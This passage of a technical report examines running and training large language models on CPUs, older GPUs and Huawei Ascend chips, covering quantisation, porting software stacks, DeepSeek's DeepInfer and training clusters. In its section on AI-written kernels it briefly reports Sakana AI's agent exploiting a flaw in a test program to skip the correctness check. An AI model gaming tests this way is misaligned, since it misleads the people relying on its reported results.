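Quantisation stores each parameter in fewer bits, so the processor has less to read. A typical 4-bit method divides the parameters into small blocks and stores two ordinary numbers for each block, its minimum and a step size. Each parameter then becomes a whole number from 0 to 15:

parameter ≈ minimum + step × whole number

If a block's parameters run from −0.30 to 0.45, dividing that range into 15 equal steps makes each step 0.75 ÷ 15, or 0.05. A parameter of 0.17 is closest to step 9, which the processor reads back as 0.15. The error of 0.02 is small, but similar rounding errors occur across the model's billions of parameters.

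Quantized formats usually keep the more sensitive parameters at higher precision. The "4-bit" DeepSeek-R1 that Wang and colleagues tested takes up 404 gigabytes, or an average of 4.8 bits per parameter. It is 40% smaller than the 8-bit version but ran only 30% faster, at 28 tokens a second on their server. That is about the expected gain, since the CPU's work on the experts takes only around 60% of the decoding time.

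The loss of accuracy is small at 4 bits and grows quickly below that. In 2023 the developers of llama.cpp, a popular free program for running models on CPUs, tested a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. Their 4-bit format raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by about 1%, and their 2-bit format raised it by about 15%. Perplexity may not reflect errors in long or difficult tasks, so a public service should test a quantised model on its own work and in its own languages.

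The largest open models already use about 4 bits per parameter, so there is less to gain from compressing them further. The Chinese model Kimi K3 has 2.78 trillion parameters and takes up 1.42 terabytes, according to the model-hosting site Hugging Face. That is more than Wang and colleagues' server can hold. *First Kimi K3 benchmark on home lab achieves 4 tokens per second* describes one user's attempt to run a 2-bit version with 768 gigabytes of DDR5 memory and two RTX 5090 GPUs, which generated about 4 tokens a second.

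### Models trained with three-valued parameters

BitNet, a design from Microsoft, trains models at very low precision from the start, which avoids the damage caused by compressing a finished model. Every parameter in its main layers is −1, 0 or 1, which in theory takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Multiplying by such a parameter means adding a number, subtracting it or skipping it.

Microsoft trained a 2-billion-parameter BitNet model on 4 trillion tokens. On an Intel laptop processor, it took 29 milliseconds to generate each token, or about 34 tokens a second, according to the *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (2025). Qwen2.5 1.5B, a conventional model of similar size, took 65 milliseconds per token and averaged about one point higher on the report's benchmarks.

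*1-bit AI Infra* (2024) reports that Microsoft's software can run a 100-billion-parameter BitNet on a single CPU at 5 to 7 tokens a second. But that model was a stand-in for measuring speed, and nobody had trained it to be useful. *Litespark Inference For CPUs* (2026) used the 2-billion-parameter model because its developers found no other sizeable public model of this kind. A country that wants a larger one would probably have to train it, which requires the accelerators the country is short of.

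### India's "AI without GPUs"

Ziroh Labs, an Indian start-up, launched Kompact AI with the Indian Institute of Technology Madras (IIT Madras) in April 2025. The software runs models on CPUs without quantising them. IIT Madras (2025) announced that Ziroh had prepared 17 models, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama, and that the software handled models with fewer than 50 billion parameters at least three times as fast as the state of the art. The launch announcement did not include speeds in tokens per second. ForkLog's *Indian Startup Develops System for Running AI Models on CPUs*, relaying Bloomberg, describes a demonstration of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 on a laptop with a Xeon processor.

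A consultant at IIT Madras's technology foundation told Outlook Business (*How IIT Madras, Ziroh Labs Are Ditching Expensive GPUs*) that the threefold gain came from a comparison with llama.cpp at the institute. IIT Madras is Ziroh's partner, so the test was not independent. Llama.cpp is also a weak baseline, because *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that Intel's own free library, which uses AMX, ran Llama 2 7B considerably faster.

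DIGITIMES's *India's Ziroh Labs pitches CPU-first AI compute as power-hungry GPUs face scrutiny* reports stronger, later claims from Ziroh: 164 tokens a second for one user at 16 bits, comparable to Nvidia's A100 GPU, and about 2,500 across a batch. Ziroh did not name the model, and speed depends heavily on model size. A two-CPU server that reads 1,200 gigabytes a second from memory can reach 164 tokens a second only if it reads at most 7.3 gigabytes per token, which is about 3.7 billion parameters at 16 bits. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the server's limit is 75 tokens a second and an A100's is about 125. Ziroh could exceed these limits by producing several tokens in each pass, but a GPU could do that too. The company's highest figure, 10,000 tokens a second, relies on reusing results from similar earlier queries.

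Ziroh says Intel and AMD have tested Kompact AI, but neither appears to have published results. Outlook Business' *Indian Start-Up Ziroh Labs Cuts AI Inferencing Costs by 50% Using CPUs* reports the consultant saying in 2025 that benchmark results would be "out shortly" and that the software was not optimised for training. There seems to be no public independent test that names the model, the processor and the speed. Kompact AI may well be good software for small models, which Ziroh now markets it for. Deccan Chronicle's *Ziroh Labs Launches Kompact AI* describes packaged systems for clinics, schools and shops. The evidence does not support treating it as a replacement for India's GPUs.

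### Older GPUs and consumer cards

Second-hand data-centre GPUs and gaming cards read memory faster than most CPUs, but each has much less of it. The table uses manufacturers' specifications. Its last two columns apply the decode limit to an 8-billion-parameter model at 8 bits, with one user and maximum power draw.

| Processor | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Power (W) | Tokens a second, at most | Joules per token |
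|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 (2017) | 32 | 900 | 300 | 113 | 2.7 |
| Nvidia RTX 3090 (2020) | 24 | 936 | 350 | 117 | 3.0 |
| Nvidia L4 (2023) | 24 | 300 | 72 | 38 | 1.9 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 (2025) | 32 | 1,792 | 575 | 224 | 2.6 |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 80 | 3,350 | 700 | 419 | 1.7 |
| 96-core Xeon 6 CPU | 1,000 or more | 614 | 500 | 77 | 6.5 |

For a single user, the V100 needs only about 60% more energy per token than the H100. The H100's lead can be even smaller in practice. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured single-user decoding with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that the L4 used 81% of its bandwidth and the H100 only 27%. The H100 was therefore about 4 times as fast as the L4, instead of the 11 times that their bandwidths would suggest. The host CPU's time to launch each step caused the shortfall, and better software can reduce it. With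 full batches, however, V100s use more than three times as much electricity as H100s for the same work.

Small memories and slow links make these cards unsuitable for large models. The parameters of DeepSeek-R1 at 8 bits would fill 28 RTX 3090s, leaving almost no room for users' conversations. Most gaming cards communicate over PCIe, the server's general-purpose connection, at 32 or 64 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 in Nvidia's racks. Before Wang and colleagues redesigned the exchange of data between experts, it took 31% of the time in each layer during prefill, even with only two RTX 5090s. Nvidia's driver licence also bars its gaming cards from data centres, and its newest CUDA releases no longer support the V100.

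For small models, adding a few cheap graphics cards to an existing server may be the best use of limited money. Wccftech lists 2026 results from MLPerf, the main industry benchmark, in which four of Intel's 70-watt Arc Pro B50 cards ran Llama 3.1 8B 1.4 times as fast as two Xeon 6 CPUs. With a limit on response times, the cards were 2.5 times as fast. Intel is the only maker of server CPUs that submits CPU-only results to MLPerf.

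Old servers can still do light work. point.free's *A 10 year old Xeon is all you need* explains how to run Google's Gemma 4 on a 2016 server processor without a GPU. A Hacker News commenter reported 8 to 12 tokens a second on a 2012 Xeon, using a 4-bit version of Gemma 4 that uses about 4 billion of its 26 billion parameters for each token.

### What a million daily users would need

Suppose a million people each request ten 500-token answers a day, and a tenth of the traffic falls in the busiest hour. The service then has to generate about 139,000 tokens a second during that hour.

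Lenovo Press measured 8 million tokens per kilowatt-hour on the 96-core Xeon with 128 users. If each processor draws its full 500 watts, a two-processor server generates about 2,200 tokens a second. The table compares this result with DeepSeek-R1 running on Wang and colleagues' server with six users, and on the Ascend 910C at the speed Zuo and colleagues measured. The assumed power, including cooling and networking, is 1.5 kilowatts per server and 2 kilowatts per Ascend. The DeepSeek rows exclude prefill, and no row includes spare machines.

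| Model and hardware | Tokens a second | Needed at the peak | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B on two Xeon 6 CPUs | 2,200 per server | 63 servers | 0.1 MW |
| DeepSeek-R1 on two CPUs and two RTX 5090s | 35 per server | 4,000 servers | 6 MW |
| DeepSeek-R1 on Ascend 910C | 1,943 per chip | 72 chips | 0.14 MW |

A country could therefore serve a small model to a million light users from a modest room of CPU servers. Serving DeepSeek-R1 from hybrid machines would take 8,000 gaming cards, 4.6 million gigabytes of DDR5 and about 40 times as much power as using the Ascends. Each user would get about 6 tokens a second instead of 20. Heavier use would quickly make even the small model expensive to serve, since one coding agent can process more tokens in a day than the light user assumed here does in a month.

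CPUs and older cards are best suited to running small models for translation, document search, form-filling and tutoring. They are especially suitable for offices, schools and clinics that have few simultaneous users or cannot send data elsewhere. Some large companies also use CPUs for inference. CSET notes that Alibaba's cloud division advertises Intel's Xeon CPUs for this purpose, and that the South Korean company Naver has moved some AI applications from Nvidia's GPUs to Xeons.

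Training is a much worse fit for CPUs. It takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10²³ operations. At the 40 trillion operations a second that DualPace cites for a recent Xeon, 1,000 processors would need about seven months, even with no network delays. About 100 H100s at 40% utilisation would do the same work in the same time.

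## Moving models off Nvidia's software

Most AI developers write their models in PyTorch, a free Python framework that runs on many kinds of chip. They can often move a small model from an Nvidia GPU to an Ascend by changing the name of the device in the code. Large language models are harder to move because their speed depends on several layers of software beneath PyTorch, and developers usually write and test those layers for Nvidia's chips first.

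### From PyTorch to the chip

A PyTorch model is a series of operations, such as multiplying two matrices. Several pieces of software turn it into instructions for a chip:

1. **The framework**, PyTorch, checks which chip holds the data and hands each operation to that chip's software.
2. **The operator library** supplies a kernel for the operation. A kernel is a small program that does one job on one kind of chip, and chip makers tune the common ones by hand.
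3. **The compiler** can merge several operations into one kernel, which saves trips to memory. It can also record the whole sequence as a graph, which the chip then replays without waiting for the CPU to launch each kernel.
4. **The communication library** moves partial results between chips when a model is too big for one.
5. **The runtime** places the kernels in a queue on the chip.

A serving engine runs on top of all this. It groups users' requests into batches, manages each conversation's cache and calls the model for each new token. The best-known engines, vLLM and SGLang, are free.

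The table compares Nvidia's software with Huawei's, using descriptions of CANN by Zuo and colleagues and Yu.

| Layer | Nvidia | Huawei Ascend |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | PyTorch | PyTorch with the torch_npu adapter, or Huawei's MindSpore |
| Operator library | cuBLAS, cuDNN | CANN operator package |
| Languages for new kernels | CUDA C++, Triton | Ascend C, TileLang |
| Compiler | TorchInductor | Graph Engine |
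| Recorded graphs | CUDA Graphs | ACL Graph |
| Communication library | NCCL | HCCL |
| Runtime | CUDA runtime | ACL |
| Serving engine | vLLM, SGLang, TensorRT-LLM | vLLM-Ascend, SGLang |

Zuo and colleagues call porting to CANN "almost friction-free". Yu, who did it from outside Huawei, had a very different experience.

### Where a port breaks

CANN has a counterpart for nearly every part of CUDA, but the counterparts cover fewer cases. For example, the Ascend version of vLLM has no equivalent of TorchInductor, which can merge an unusual mix of operations into a new kernel.

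Launching kernels separately takes time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller of the two models DeepSeek released in April 2026, has 43 layers. If each layer needs 20 kernels and the CPU takes 5 microseconds to launch each one, the launches add 4.3 milliseconds to every token. A recorded graph avoids most of this delay, but the engine has to record a separate graph for each batch size. According to a warning in Huawei's software, recording too many graphs can exhaust memory or make the model hang.

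A new model may also need kernels that nobody has written for the chip. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, measured the effect on AMD's MI355X, a GPU with about the same peak 8-bit arithmetic and memory bandwidth as Nvidia's B300. DeepSeek V4 used a new attention method, and AMD's software at first ran much of the model on generic PyTorch code, so each user got only 1 or 2 tokens a second. After AMD's engineers replaced the generic code with optimized kernels, throughput rose more than 100-fold in about a month. Part of the gain came from storing the experts in 4 bits instead of 8, but the hardware did not change.

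Nvidia's and Huawei's software both ran DeepSeek's V4 on the day of its release. When DeepSeek released V3 and R1 more than a year earlier, only Nvidia's software ran them on the first day, so Huawei has clearly improved. But Nvidia's software is improving too. Shan and colleagues found that software changes alone raised the B200's output per megawatt about 1.7 times in the six weeks after V4's release.

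Errors that don't cause a crash are harder to catch, and Nvidia's software has them too. TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's serving engine, had a kernel that handled only vectors of 4,096 numbers, while the larger V4 model uses 7,168. At first, a check stopped the engine with an error message. Nvidia's engineers removed the check without fixing the kernel, and for more than a week the engine produced wrong text when it ran the model on default settings. Nvidia's customers could use vLLM or SGLang instead, but users of other chips have fewer engines to choose from.

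### A small team's port

A July 2026 study by Yu, of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, is one of the few detailed public accounts of moving large models to Ascend. Yu ran two versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on one server with 16 Ascend 910 devices. Each device had 64 gigabytes of memory, so it was probably either an older 910B or one of the two dies in a 910C.

The first workload ran the text model at 8-bit precision, which took about 300 gigabytes. The model graded the answers of 20 other language models to questions about values and safety, with tens of thousands of prompts for each. The second workload added a vision component and ran the model at 16-bit precision, which took about 540 gigabytes. Yu tested this version on MMMU and MMMU-Pro, two standard sets of questions about images.

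The software could split each layer across at most eight devices, which together hold 512 gigabytes of memory. The text model fitted, so Yu ran two copies of it. The vision model did not fit, so Yu used pipeline parallelism, putting some of its layers on one group of eight devices and the rest on the other group. The standard text version doesn't use pipeline parallelism, so bugs in that part of the software had gone unnoticed.

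Yu had to make twelve changes to the source code of vLLM-Ascend, the plugin that connects vLLM to Huawei's chips. In one case, the server started normally but crashed on the first real prompt because the plugin had reserved memory for the attention calculation only for text-only models. In another, the plugin merged several data streams where the layers passed from one group of devices to the other, although the model needs them separate. The server kept running, but its output was wrong.

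To get correct results, Yu also turned off features that normally make a model faster:

- **Sequence parallelism**, which divides a prompt's tokens among the devices, did not work with image data.
- **A fused kernel** that combines the experts' arithmetic with communication failed when the engine measured how much memory the vision model needed.
- **Recorded graphs** risked failures at start-up, so Yu ran the vision model without them.
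- **Speculative decoding**, in which a small model guesses the next tokens and the main model checks them, was unstable. Yu found it safest to leave it off.

Under sustained load, the devices sometimes stopped with a kernel error for an invalid memory address. Yu could not trace the cause from the serving software, so a separate program checked the server every 30 seconds and restarted it after a failure. A restart took several minutes.

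The text model's total throughput peaked at about four simultaneous request streams. With six, dozens of requests were waiting, more of them failed, and each stream's speed fell to about a fifth. A stream is probably not a single user, because six streams could leave dozens of requests waiting only if each sent many at once. Even so, it is hard to plan capacity for a server whose total throughput falls as load increases.

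Both workloads eventually ran correctly. The vision model scored 57.8% on MMMU and 48.0% on MMMU-Pro, at least as high as the reference version's scores.

Yu concludes that engineering work, not hardware, makes up most of the total cost. The study gives no hours or spending, so this is a judgement, though a plausible one for a single server. The study has one author and covers one server and one series of vLLM-Ascend releases (0.13), and later versions may have fixed many of the bugs. Yu did not run the same workloads on Nvidia GPUs and describes the speed measurements as coarse. Yu also chose unusually difficult models. Most of the reported bugs came from image data or pipeline parallelism, so a team serving only text would probably have had less trouble.

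Official instructions support that view. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Flash* explains how to run the same 8-bit text model on a single server with eight 64-gigabyte Ascends. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash (W4A8)*, from the software vendor Alauda, describes a 4-bit version that takes up 151 gigabytes and runs on eight older Ascends with 32 gigabytes each. The 4-bit version needed a nightly build of the engine, a version too new for a stable release.

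### Huawei's own port

Zuo and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 on Ascend 910C chips in Huawei's CloudMatrix 384. Huawei designed the chips and also wrote the software. The 910Cs decoded about as fast as Nvidia's H800s did in DeepSeek's own service.

Each prefill group used 16 chips, and each decode group used 160. Each chip has two dies, so a decode group had 320 dies, each holding one expert. Of these dies, 256 held R1's ordinary experts, 32 held copies of a shared expert that every token uses, and 32 held spare copies of ordinary experts to even out the load.

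Spreading the experts this widely creates a lot of traffic between chips. In a basic version, the chips exchange data three times in every layer, first to share which tokens go where, then to send the tokens, and finally to return the results. Zuo and colleagues wrote two fused kernels that combine these exchanges with the calculations around them and let each chip write directly into another's memory. They also convert each token's 7,168 numbers from 16 bits to 8 before sending them, which cuts the data from about 14 kilobytes to 7.

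The system keeps cached conversations in a shared pool of ordinary memory that every chip can read at the same speed, so any free chip can take the next request. In many other systems, the request has to go to the machine that already holds the conversation, even if that machine is busy.

During prefill, each of DeepSeek's H800s processed 4,026 prompt tokens a second in live traffic, not counting cached ones. In Huawei's controlled test, each 910C processed 6,688, about 1.7 times as many. Zuo and colleagues also report that R1's accuracy at 8 bits was close to that of DeepSeek's official service on 16 benchmarks.

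### DeepInfer

DeepSeek has since shown that Ascends can handle real traffic. It released DeepInfer, the serving engine behind its own products, on 20 October 2026, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026). The first release supported the Ascend 950, but all its published benchmarks came from Nvidia chips. On 1 December, DeepSeek released the code it uses to serve DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on Ascends.

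Along with the code, DeepSeek published figures from two hours of live service. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that the average request contained about 98,000 tokens of input. Half of the requests got their first token within 277 milliseconds, and each stream then produced about 138 tokens a second. The 277-millisecond figure depends heavily on caching. Without it, the system would have had to process about 350,000 input tokens a second for a single request. The decoding speed is more informative. Each token took about 7 milliseconds, roughly half the 15-millisecond limit in Huawei's strictest test of R1, though V4.1-Flash is a smaller model and the chips are newer.

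DeepSeek did not publish the total number of tokens each Ascend generates, but its revenue figures give a rough indication. It earns $17.60 an hour from each Ascend at off-peak prices, according to *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code for Huawei's Ascend* (Chu, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. In October, DeepSeek reported $38 for each GPU. If the traffic was similar, an Ascend did slightly less than half as much work as a GPU. The roofline model would predict about the same ratio for decode, since the 950DT has half the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs.

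Several design choices explain DeepInfer's speed:

- **Scheduling ahead.** The CPU prepares the next batch while the chip is still working on the current one, so the chip rarely has to wait. Leiphone's *DeepSeek 又一开源重器！深挖 DeepInfer 究竟藏着多少技术狠活？* explains that this is difficult because the CPU doesn't yet know how many tokens the current step will produce. The engine reserves enough memory for the largest possible number, and the chip corrects the lengths when the result is known.
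- **Selective guessing.** A small model proposes five tokens at a time and DeepInfer estimates which ones the main model will accept. It checks only the likeliest, which cuts the number of checks by about 30%. DeepSeek estimates that this raises throughput by 4% to 7%.
- **Shorter prefill.** Only the last 128 tokens of each prompt go through the model's decoder layers a second time. DeepSeek says this nearly halves the arithmetic in prefill.
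- **Widely spread experts.** DeepSeek spreads the experts over 2 to 8 chips for prefill and 64 to 128 for decode.

The public version is less complete than the one DeepSeek uses. Riley (2026), in *DeepSeek open-sources DeepInfer, the inference framework behind its production services*, notes that DeepSeek held back the code that manages cached conversations and balances load between machines. Operators themselves also have to split prefill and decode between machines. Two features, which make the output identical from one run to the next, work only on Nvidia chips. In October DeepInfer supported just one model, V4.1-Flash, and the smallest setup DeepSeek considered efficient had 64 GPUs for prefill and 64 for decode.

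### Why the results differ so much

Unlike Yu, DeepSeek had help from Huawei. According to the South China Morning Post, Huawei said the two companies worked closely together before V4's release and credited this for much better performance on its chips. DeepSeek also designed V4 partly with Ascend in mind. Its technical report describes tests on both Nvidia and Ascend chips of its method for spreading experts, according to the Hangzhou government's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break from Nvidia* (2026).

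DeepSeek also had a narrower task. Its engineers had to make one model work in one setup, and they could change the model, the engine and the kernels. Yu used a general engine, which has to support many models, with a combination of features that its developers had not tested.

Scale matters even more, because finding and fixing a bug takes about the same work whether a company has 16 chips or 160,000, the number of 950DTs DeepSeek plans to install in one data centre. A 5% gain in throughput would be equivalent to adding 8,000 chips there, but less than one on Yu's server, which is too little to justify months of work.

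DeepSeek's release will help some users much more than others. A Chinese cloud company with hundreds of Ascend 950s can copy most of DeepSeek's work. Yu could not use it, because DeepInfer does not support the Ascend 910 and its smallest efficient setup is eight times the size of Yu's server. Most national programmes outside China are closer to Yu's position than to DeepSeek's. They would do best to choose models and settings that the chip maker has already tested, even if a newer model is slightly better.

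### Portable kernels and plugins

The most direct way to reduce the effort of porting is to write kernels that work on several kinds of chip. Triton, a language OpenAI released in 2021, lets a programmer describe what should happen to a block of data. A compiler for each chip then divides the work and assigns the data to memory. Triton began on Nvidia GPUs, and versions now exist for AMD's GPUs and Huawei's Ascends.

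Portable code is not automatically fast. *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (2025) describes an attention kernel that IBM researchers wrote entirely in Triton. Their first version reached 19.7% of the speed of the best existing kernel. After they improved the algorithm and tuned its settings for each chip, it reached 105.9%. The kernel runs on both Nvidia and AMD GPUs, which resemble each other much more than either resembles an Ascend or a TPU.

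AMD's work on V4 suggests that portable languages are most useful for getting a model running quickly. Its engineers used Triton for the experts in one serving engine while AMD's own, faster kernel was broken, and switched to that kernel once they had repaired it. For attention, they replaced generic code with a kernel in TileLang, a newer language that gives the programmer more control over where data is stored, and later replaced that kernel with one in Triton.

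That control is useful on Ascends, where software has to manage many small buffers. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 DeepSeek released Ascend support for TileLang and for several of its own kernel libraries. These libraries cover matrix multiplication, attention and communication between experts, the parts of a new DeepSeek model most likely to need new kernels.

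Plugins reduce the work of adapting a serving engine to new hardware. A chip maker can use one to add its hardware to vLLM without changing vLLM itself, and users keep the same commands and interface. However, vLLM-Ascend replaces large parts of vLLM with its own versions, which lag behind the originals. Yu had to keep every component at a fixed version because an update to any of them could change the results. Ascend users can also try a second engine, SGLang, whose *Best Practice on Ascend NPU* gives tested settings for DeepSeek and Qwen models.

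Google and Amazon have taken a similar route with PyTorch. For years PyTorch ran on both TPUs and Trainium through XLA, a Google compiler that converts a whole section of the model at once. In October 2025 vLLM's developers introduced a new TPU version that converts PyTorch models to JAX, Google's own framework, before compiling them, and reported that this raised throughput by about 20%. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Google was working with Meta on TorchTPU, a project to make TPUs fully compatible with PyTorch. The same month Amazon announced TorchNeuron, which lets PyTorch run operations on Trainium one by one, as it does on a GPU. Developers still have to rewrite custom CUDA kernels for both chips.

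### Kernels written by AI

AI agents could do much of this rewriting, but early results were poor. KernelBench, which Stanford researchers introduced in February 2025, tests whether models can write faster kernels for 250 PyTorch tasks. The best models wrote correct code that matched PyTorch's speed on fewer than 20% of the tasks.

The same month, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced an agent whose kernels supposedly ran 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch. Outside users soon found that some of the kernels did not work. Sakana acknowledged that its agent had exploited a flaw in the test program to avoid the correctness check.

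Better-tested systems have since produced real gains. Google's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, made an important matrix multiplication kernel for TPUs 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Meta reported in December 2025 that its KernelEvolve agent had solved all 250 KernelBench tasks. The agent also wrote correct kernels for 160 PyTorch operations on three kinds of hardware, including Meta's own accelerator, and reduced weeks of work to hours.

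Ascend kernels are harder for language models to write because the models were trained on far less Ascend code than CUDA code. *AscendKernelGen* (2026) describes an attempt to fix this by training a model on Ascend examples. On the paper's more complex tasks, the original model never produced code that compiled, even with ten attempts at each. After the training, it produced code that compiled for 95.5% of the tasks and gave correct results for 64.3%. General models have improved a great deal since then, so the gap is probably smaller now. Huawei also began open-sourcing CANN in August 2025, which gives models more examples to learn from.

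These tests mostly check one kernel at a time. Many of Yu's bugs appeared only when several features ran together, so a server could be broken even if an agent wrote each kernel correctly. Yu recommends running the same input through a trusted version of the model and comparing the results layer by layer. An agent could run this comparison after every change. The trusted version can run on an ordinary CPU, so a team without Nvidia hardware can still check its port.

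## Training large models on clusters of weaker chips

A large training run has hundreds of thousands of steps. At each step, the cluster runs a batch of text through the model, measures how badly the model predicted it, and calculates a gradient, which shows how to change each parameter to reduce the error. A program called the optimiser then adjusts the parameters.

During training, all the chips work on the same model and must exchange results before the next step can start, so one slow chip delays the whole cluster and one broken chip usually stops it. Once the model is finished, copies of it can run independently, so if one server fails, the others keep answering users.

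Training also needs more memory than inference. In a common set-up, training takes about 16 bytes per parameter to store the parameter, its gradient and the optimiser state, while inference at 8-bit precision takes one byte. Training a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 therefore needs about 10.7 terabytes, the entire memory of 84 Ascend 910Cs, not counting intermediate results.

### How much arithmetic a run takes

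A simple rule estimates the work:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Running a token through the model takes about two operations per active parameter, as in prefill. Calculating the gradient takes about four more, because it requires computing both how to change each layer's parameters and what error to pass back to the previous layer. This estimate leaves out attention, which takes a growing share of the computation as texts get longer.

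Training a model with 37 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A cluster of 10,000 chips with a peak of 0.5 petaflops each, running at 30% utilisation, does 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and finishes in about 26 days. The same number of H100s at 40% utilisation finishes in about 10 days. The weaker chips double the training time, and the lower utilisation increases it by another third. Finishing in 10 days would take about 26,000 of the weaker chips.

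The example closely resembles DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 is based on. DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800s, which took 2.66 million GPU-hours, or about 54 days. The rule implies that each H800 did about 340 trillion useful operations a second, or 35% of its 16-bit peak, although DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8 bits.

### Dividing the work

Engineers combine several ways of spreading a model over thousands of chips. In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and works on different text, and the groups average their gradients at the end of each step. Tensor parallelism splits single matrices between chips, which must then exchange results several times in every layer. Expert parallelism puts different experts on different chips. In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds some of the layers and passes its results to the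 next group.

A pipeline saves memory but leaves chips idle while it fills and empties. If the cluster cuts each batch into equal portions, then in a basic schedule:

idle share = (stages − 1) ÷ (portions + stages − 1)

With four stages and eight portions, the chips are idle for 3/11 of the time, or 27%.

*TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), a report by the state-owned company China Telecom, describes pretraining the Xing 4 model on 8,192 Ascend 910C chips. Pretraining is the long first phase of training, on general text. Xing 4 has 285 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active. The company's engineers tested several changes on 1,024 Ascend processors, using texts of about 262,000 tokens.

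| Set-up | Time per step |
|---|---|
| Four-stage pipeline | 36.4 s |
| Four-stage pipeline with a finer schedule | 34.2 s |
| No pipeline; parameters divided among nearby chips | 31.8 s |
| The same, with no duplicated optimiser work | 28.9 s |
| The same, recalculating fewer intermediate results | 26.9 s |
| As at 28.9 s, but finishing some gradients earlier | 24.5 s |

The engineers removed the pipeline by dividing each layer's parameters among chips on the same fast network. The chips assemble a full layer just before using it and discard it afterwards. Only the gradients travel between networks, and most of that transfer happens during computation.

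The optimiser was another source of waste. It needs whole matrices, so every chip that held a slice of a matrix had been assembling the full matrix and repeating the same calculation. The engineers assigned each matrix to one chip, which does the calculation and sends the results to the others. The last two rows come from separate tests, so their savings may not be additive, but the best set-up did the same work as the first in two-thirds of the time on identical hardware.

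The six-operations rule leaves out almost all the work of attention and the search for relevant earlier tokens. In this test, those two steps took about 73 of the 115 milliseconds of computation in one layer's forward pass.

China Telecom also changed the model to suit the chip. The Ascend 910C is strong at matrix multiplication but weaker at vector operations and at reading memory. A version of Xing 4 with 45 wide layers trained about 10% faster than one with 60 narrower layers, because more of its work was matrix multiplication. Huawei had taken the same approach a year earlier for *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), when its engineers simulated about 10,000 designs before training. The simulator predicted the duration of a real training step to within about 10%.

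### Huawei's larger scale-up domains

Huawei makes up for slower chips by connecting more of them in one scale-up domain, the group of chips that share a system's fastest network. The table uses Epoch AI's figures for the networks and multiplies each chip's peak 8-bit rate by the number of chips. For the Ascend 950, that rate is the 1 petaflop Huawei announced.

| System | Chips | Link per chip (TB/s) | Peak 8-bit arithmetic (petaflops) |
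|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia NVL72, B300 | 72 | 0.9 | 320 |
| Nvidia NVL72, Rubin | 72 | 1.8 | 1,260 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.4 | 580 |
| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | 1.0 | 8,200 |

On paper, one Atlas 950 SuperPoD can do as much arithmetic as about 25 racks of B300s. But the link speeds in the table are not directly comparable across systems.

Nvidia's rack and the CloudMatrix have non-blocking networks, in which all the chips can send data at full speed at once, whichever chips they send it to. To make this possible, the links out of each CloudMatrix server can carry as much data as the links within it. Each server has eight Ascends and seven switch chips. Zuo and colleagues report that bandwidth falls by less than 3% when data cross from one server to another. The network needs a lot of extra equipment, and four of the system's 16 racks hold only switches.

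Huawei cannot extend this design to 8,192 chips, according to Epoch AI. The SuperPoD joins 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the full system. Its network is blocking, which means that distant chips share links that can't carry everyone's traffic at once. Each chip can send 1 terabyte a second into the network, but data may reach distant chips more slowly. For example, if a rack's outgoing links could carry 16 terabytes a second and all 64 chips sent data out at full speed, each chip would get a quarter of its nominal speed. Huawei has not published the system's bisection bandwidth, the total capacity between one half of the system and the other, which would show how severe this limit is.

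A blocking network can still support efficient training. Google trains its largest models on large TPU pods, which also have blocking networks. Each TPU in these pods connects directly to only six neighbours, so data for a distant chip must pass through other chips. Google arranges the work so that the heaviest traffic stays between neighbours. Huawei's customers will need equally good software, and there are no public training results from the 8,192-chip system yet to show whether they have it.

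### Power and faults

Larger clusters of weaker chips use more electricity. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that a CloudMatrix system draws 559 kilowatts, compared with 145 for a rack of Nvidia's GB200s, and can do 1.7 times as much 16-bit arithmetic. Each operation therefore uses about 2.3 times as much electricity at peak performance. At the worked example's utilisation rates, the training run would use about 5.7 gigawatt-hours on CloudMatrix systems and 1.9 on GB200s. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, the difference is less than $400,000, which is small compared with the price of the chips. Getting a large enough grid connection is usually harder than paying for the electricity.

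Faults are a more serious problem, because their number grows with the number of parts. When Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. After a fault, the operator replaces the faulty machine and restarts from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and optimiser state. If each fault wastes 15 minutes, a cluster like Meta's loses about 8% of its time. A cluster with twice as many chips, each half as fast but with the same fault rate, loses about 16%.

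Huawei's systems also rely heavily on optical links between racks. Epoch AI notes that the extra switches, ports and optical modules fail more often than the equipment in a single 72-chip rack.

Some faults only slow the cluster down. If the CPU in one server pauses to do other work, its Ascend chips wait for instructions, and the rest of the cluster's chips wait for those chips. To prevent this, China Telecom reserved particular CPU cores for training.

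### Models trained from scratch on Chinese chips

Announcements often describe a model as "built on" Chinese chips. This can mean that a company used the chips to train the model from scratch, to adjust an existing model, or only to run the finished model. Training from scratch is the hardest of the three, and there are now several credible examples of it.

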